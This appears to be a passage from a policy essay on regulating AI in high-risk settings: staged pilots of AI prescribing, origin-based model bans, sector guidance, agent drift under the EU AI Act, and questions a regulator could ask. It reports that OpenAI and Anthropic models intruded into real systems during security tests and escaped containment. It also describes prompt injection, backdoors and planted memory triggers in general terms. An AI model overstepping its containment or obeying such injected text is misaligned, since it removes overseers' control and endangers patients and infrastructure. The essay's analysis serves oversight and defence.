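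The stages include few patients. If physicians find no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. These limits would be far too loose for opioids. They might be tolerable for acne cream, although some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why the first stage is useful. Before Doctronic began renewing prescriptions, its data showed the AI agreeing with doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of real use, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The two agreement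 figures may not measure quite the same thing, the sample was small, and a disagreement does not mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, which is presumably why the state has begun an independent review. Still, the company's figures from before launch would not have revealed the gap.

After those five months, doctors were still checking the AI's work. The pilot requires them to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone, and a random sample of about 10% afterwards, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class is sensible, because good results with blood pressure tablets are weak evidence that the AI will handle antidepressants well.

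Neither pilot's stages measure resistance to attack. Most patients in a pilot are honest, and a physician who reviews a sensible-looking prescription cannot tell whether the patient's answers or photographs were false. The restricted list of drugs is patients' main protection from attackers, since the most anyone can gain by deceiving Nolla's AI is an acne treatment. If Utah lengthens the list, it should treat the AI as a new system and start again at the first stage, with planted attacks among the test cases. A rule that relaxes supervision after a fixed number of patients should also set a condition on results, because otherwise a system could advance on patient numbers alone.

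### Excluding models by origin

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record reported the proposal in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs called the models' spread through American companies a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years.

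A developer's origin matters when assessing the risk of a backdoor, because testing may not reveal one and the buyer has to decide whether to trust the developer. If a hostile government could compel the developer to plant one, a power grid operator can reasonably avoid that developer as a precaution. The chairs are also right about timing, because an operator can refuse a model much more easily than remove it from dozens of products.

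A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks by outsiders. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, prompt injections worked more often on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model, than on Moonshot's Kimi K2, a Chinese one, though less often than on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, which is also Chinese. An operator that replaced Kimi with Gemini would have ended up with a model that was easier to hijack. All three models are old now, but nationality is no more likely to determine how robust their successors are. American developers also train on web data that anyone can poison.

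Open weights have a security advantage too. An operator can run the model on isolated computers, where it cannot send data back to its developer, and can keep using the same version after testing it. Isolation limits what a backdoor can do but does not remove it. If the chairs are concerned about hidden behaviour, a rule limiting the power of untrusted models would address it more directly, and would also cover an American model with an unknown history. A ban by origin is simpler to enforce and may be justified for a few critical systems, as long as nobody assumes the permitted models are safe.

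### What sector authorities have said

Authorities that supervise machinery and medicines have issued the bluntest judgments. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with partners in Australia and other countries, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs power stations, factories and water plants. CISA and its partners advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in those settings.

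A July 2025 draft of the EU's rules on manufacturing medicines, known as Annex 22, rules out generative AI and large language models for critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other applications, it calls for qualified staff to check the output. It also rules out, for critical applications, models that keep learning while in use and models that may give different answers to the same input.

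In both documents, whether a technology is allowed depends on what it is used for. Under Annex 22, a drug factory may use a language model to draft a training manual but not to decide whether a batch is fit for sale. That exclusion addresses predictability more than attacks, so preventing prompt injection would not be enough to lift it.

Data protection authorities have focused on agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's authority adopted a "rule of 2" in guidance from February 2026. Without human oversight, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects people. The idea goes back to Simon Willison, and Meta published a version for agents in October 2025.

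The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, and it catches the most dangerous agents. A hospital assistant that reads outsiders' letters, searches patient records and prescribes drugs would break it. But the rule works better as a signal to look closer than as a final verdict, because it ignores how much harm each action can do. Read strictly, it also catches a model that reads the same letters but can only fill in a restricted form and add patients to a waiting list, since the letters are both untrusted and sensitive and the waiting list affects people. A system can also satisfy the rule through human oversight, which may be weak protection when the human is tired.

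The Dutch data protection authority warned that highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems create serious risks, and that the organisation using them remains fully accountable. This leaves each organisation to decide whether to use them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners went further, recommending agents only for low-risk tasks.

Banking supervisors have asked for plans rather than imposing bans. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026) reports that on 7 July the European Central Bank sent a letter telling the large banks it supervises to submit action plans on AI and cybersecurity by 31 October. The plans had to cover governance, resources, timetables, vulnerabilities and dependence on suppliers, and bank boards had to assess whether they had the staff and budget for faster patching. The letter is mainly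 about attackers who use AI, so a bank could comply and still give its own AI system too much power. But it shows that a supervisor can demand evidence of preparation before a law on high-risk AI takes effect.

### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues argue that providers cannot currently legally place high-risk agents on the EU market if the agents' behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

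Changes in an AI system can be divided into three kinds. The first is adaptation that is part of the design, such as when an agent picks a tool from a documented list or retrieves a file. This causes no legal difficulty if the provider tested and recorded it beforehand. The second is continued learning, in which the provider updates the model's weights with data from real use. This may count as a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, and it may then require a new assessment. The third and hardest is emergent drift, in which an agent might build up a memory over many sessions, combine its tools in new ways, or gradually take on tasks outside its documented purpose.

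The argument is that a provider must show that its agent stays within the behaviour the provider assessed. Without a record of the agent's memory, tools and rules at each moment, the provider cannot tell a real change from the model's ordinary variation between answers. It therefore cannot show that it meets the Act's requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

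The claim is better read as a forecast than as a statement of current law. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that these requirements were already binding, but lawmakers later postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses.

Its legal reasoning is mostly sound. The provider has to demonstrate compliance, so missing evidence counts against it, even though failure to detect a change does not prove that one occurred. The Act also requires logs that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification, and a provider whose logs cannot do this fails that requirement whether or not its agent has drifted.

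Statistics can often distinguish drift from chance variation without replayable records, so Nannini and colleagues overstate the technical point when they say the two become indistinguishable. Suppose an agent marked 5% of letters as urgent during assessment and marks 7% of 1,000 similar letters as urgent in a later month. If nothing had changed, a share that high would occur less than 1% of the time. The hospital could conclude that the agent or the letters had changed, but it would need records to find out which.

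This method fails for rare actions. If an agent begins to send one file in 20,000 to the wrong address, the monthly totals will look normal. An attacker could cause this drift by planting text in the agent's memory that takes effect only under certain conditions. For rare actions with severe consequences, a fixed limit on the agent's permissions is therefore a better safeguard than monitoring.

The claim also depends heavily on the word "untraceable", since a provider can often make drift traceable. Nannini and colleagues propose regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous comparison with the original assessment, and thresholds that trigger a new assessment. A provider can avoid much of the problem by clearing the agent's memory after every task and keeping its model and tools unchanged. The claim therefore excludes only agents whose providers want open-ended memory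 and behaviour without keeping the records needed to trace drift, and it is persuasive for those agents.

### The Commission's plan and investigations

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) is meant to give Europe more of its own evidence. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. It must cover cybersecurity and will assess what models can do and how well their developers' safeguards work. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Joint Research Centre are to build a secure testing platform with simulated copies of critical infrastructure by the end of 2026.

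The plan creates no new legal duties and won't determine whether an AI assistant is fit to read a hospital's referral letters. The evaluation capacity will study systemic risks from the most advanced models, such as the risk that they help criminals write attacks. A model found harmless in that evaluation could still obey a hidden instruction in a referral letter. The testing platform will measure how well AI performs security work, such as finding vulnerabilities, and the Commission says the platform will not check models for compliance with the AI Act. The simulated infrastructure comes closest to what regulators of high-risk uses need, because testers could let an attacker take over a power company's AI agent there without risking a blackout.

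The Commission currently has stronger powers over general-purpose models than over most high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access, require safeguards, and fine developers up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a model would affect every hospital or bank product built on it, including products whose own controls worked well.

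The first test of these powers concerns the intrusions that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during security tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

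The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to this activity. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) contrasts his view with that of an unnamed Commission official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

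The comparison explains why the public would want a regulator to act but does not show that this law allows it. A regulator could argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the companies the models entered were real. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which does not describe an accident well. A regulator could also argue that a company can bring a model within the Act by using it internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they never released it. This matters for OpenAI because a research model for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

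Reporting duties are also uncertain. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the intrusion. The uncertainty matters to regulators of high-risk uses because a developer's tests often provide the earliest evidence of how a model behaves when its containment fails. If an exemption keeps that evidence from regulators, they may first see it after the model is in a hospital's product.

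### Questions a regulator could ask

The following sequence is a synthesis of the cases above and of the evidence on attacks and controls. No authority has adopted it.

1. What will the system do, and whom could an attacker harm by controlling it?
2. Who can supply the text, images or data that reach the model?
3. What is the worst that a hostile stranger could do with the system's permissions, and could anyone undo it?
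4. Which control prevents that outcome whatever the model outputs?
5. Have independent testers attacked the whole system and adapted to its controls?
6. Does the remaining risk meet criteria that the provider set before the tests?
7. Can the provider detect a change in the system's behaviour and stop the system in time?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because a regulator can answer the first four from design documents, permissions and a few interviews before anyone pays for testing. If the worst outcome is severe and irreversible and no control prevents it, the regulator can refuse approval at the fourth question. If the answer to the fifth or sixth is poor, a supervised trial or tighter limits may be appropriate. If the answer to the seventh is no, approval would have little value after the first update.

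For example, a bank might want a language model to copy income and debts from loan applicants' documents, and a power company might want an agent to carry out whatever its suppliers' technical bulletins recommend. The answers in the table assume that the bank has prepared well.

| Question | Bank's document reader | Power company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function and harm | Copies figures; a wrong loan decision | Changes equipment settings; a blackout |
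| 2. Sources of input | Any applicant | Anyone who can forge a bulletin |
| 3. Worst outcome | False figures in one application, which staff can correct | Deaths, which nobody can undo |
| 4. Dependable control | Software compares figures with payroll and credit records | None, because the bulletin decides the action |
| 5. Adaptive testing | 3,000 varied hostile documents, none of which got a false figure past the check | Cannot replace the missing control |
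| 6. Criteria set in advance | At most one false figure in 1,000 hostile documents | Not reached |
| 7. Detecting change | Fixed model version and monthly spot checks | Not reached |
| Result | Permit for a limited period | Refuse in this form |

The bank's 3,000 successful tests are barely enough to support its limit of one in 1,000, provided that the documents were independent and represented the attacks it will face. The regulator should withdraw permission if the bank replaces the model or stops comparing its results with outside records. If the bank also wanted the model to judge an applicant's character from a covering letter, it could no longer answer the fourth question, because there is no record that could be used to check that judgement.

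The power company can return to the regulator with a different system. If the agent only drafted changes, and an engineer checked each one against a bulletin obtained directly from the supplier, the regulator could move on to testing, which would have to include the engineers. A hospital assistant that fills in a restricted form would probably fall between the two cases and warrant a staged trial, because software can check only some of its answers.

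### Expertise, speed and hidden use

Regulators may lack the expertise to judge the answers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents takes deep technical knowledge and costly investment that governments are struggling to provide. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports criticism within the EU of how quickly the Act is being enforced and how well its enforcement is resourced.

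The EU has one partial remedy in its scientific panel of independent experts, which national authorities can ask for support under an EU regulation. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. But its part-time advisers cannot assess thousands of hospital and recruitment products. It would be better to ask for evidence that a generalist can check. An inspector needs specialist help to judge a new training method, but can establish fairly easily whether an AI assistant's account can prescribe drugs. Where the provider carries the burden of proof, the regulator can also send back evidence it cannot understand.

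Verdicts can also go out of date within months. Claude Opus 5 resisted browser attacks far better than its predecessor, so a refusal based on the older model would soon have looked too strict. An approval based on Opus 5's early programming results would have looked reckless after the results from Gray Swan's new attacker. Every verdict should therefore have an expiry date, as Utah's 12-month agreement does, and state what would reopen it earlier, such as a new model, a new tool or a successful new attack. A verdict will last longer if it is based on what a system is permitted to do rather than on a success rate.

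The last objection is that refusing to approve a technology leads people to use it where regulators cannot see. If a regulator forbids hospitals to use AI for referral letters, a busy doctor may paste a letter into a public chatbot, with no restricted form, no log and no check against the patient's records. The patient would be worse off than with an approved assistant. This is a strong argument against banning language models from a whole field, because a regulator cannot monitor every phone.

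People may use a prohibited AI tool in secret, but that is a much weaker argument for granting the tool dangerous permissions than for allowing its basic use. A doctor can use a chatbot in secret, but the chatbot cannot issue prescriptions through the hospital's system unless the hospital connects it. Regulators can inspect those connections and make secret use less tempting by approving a narrow version that does the tedious part of the work.
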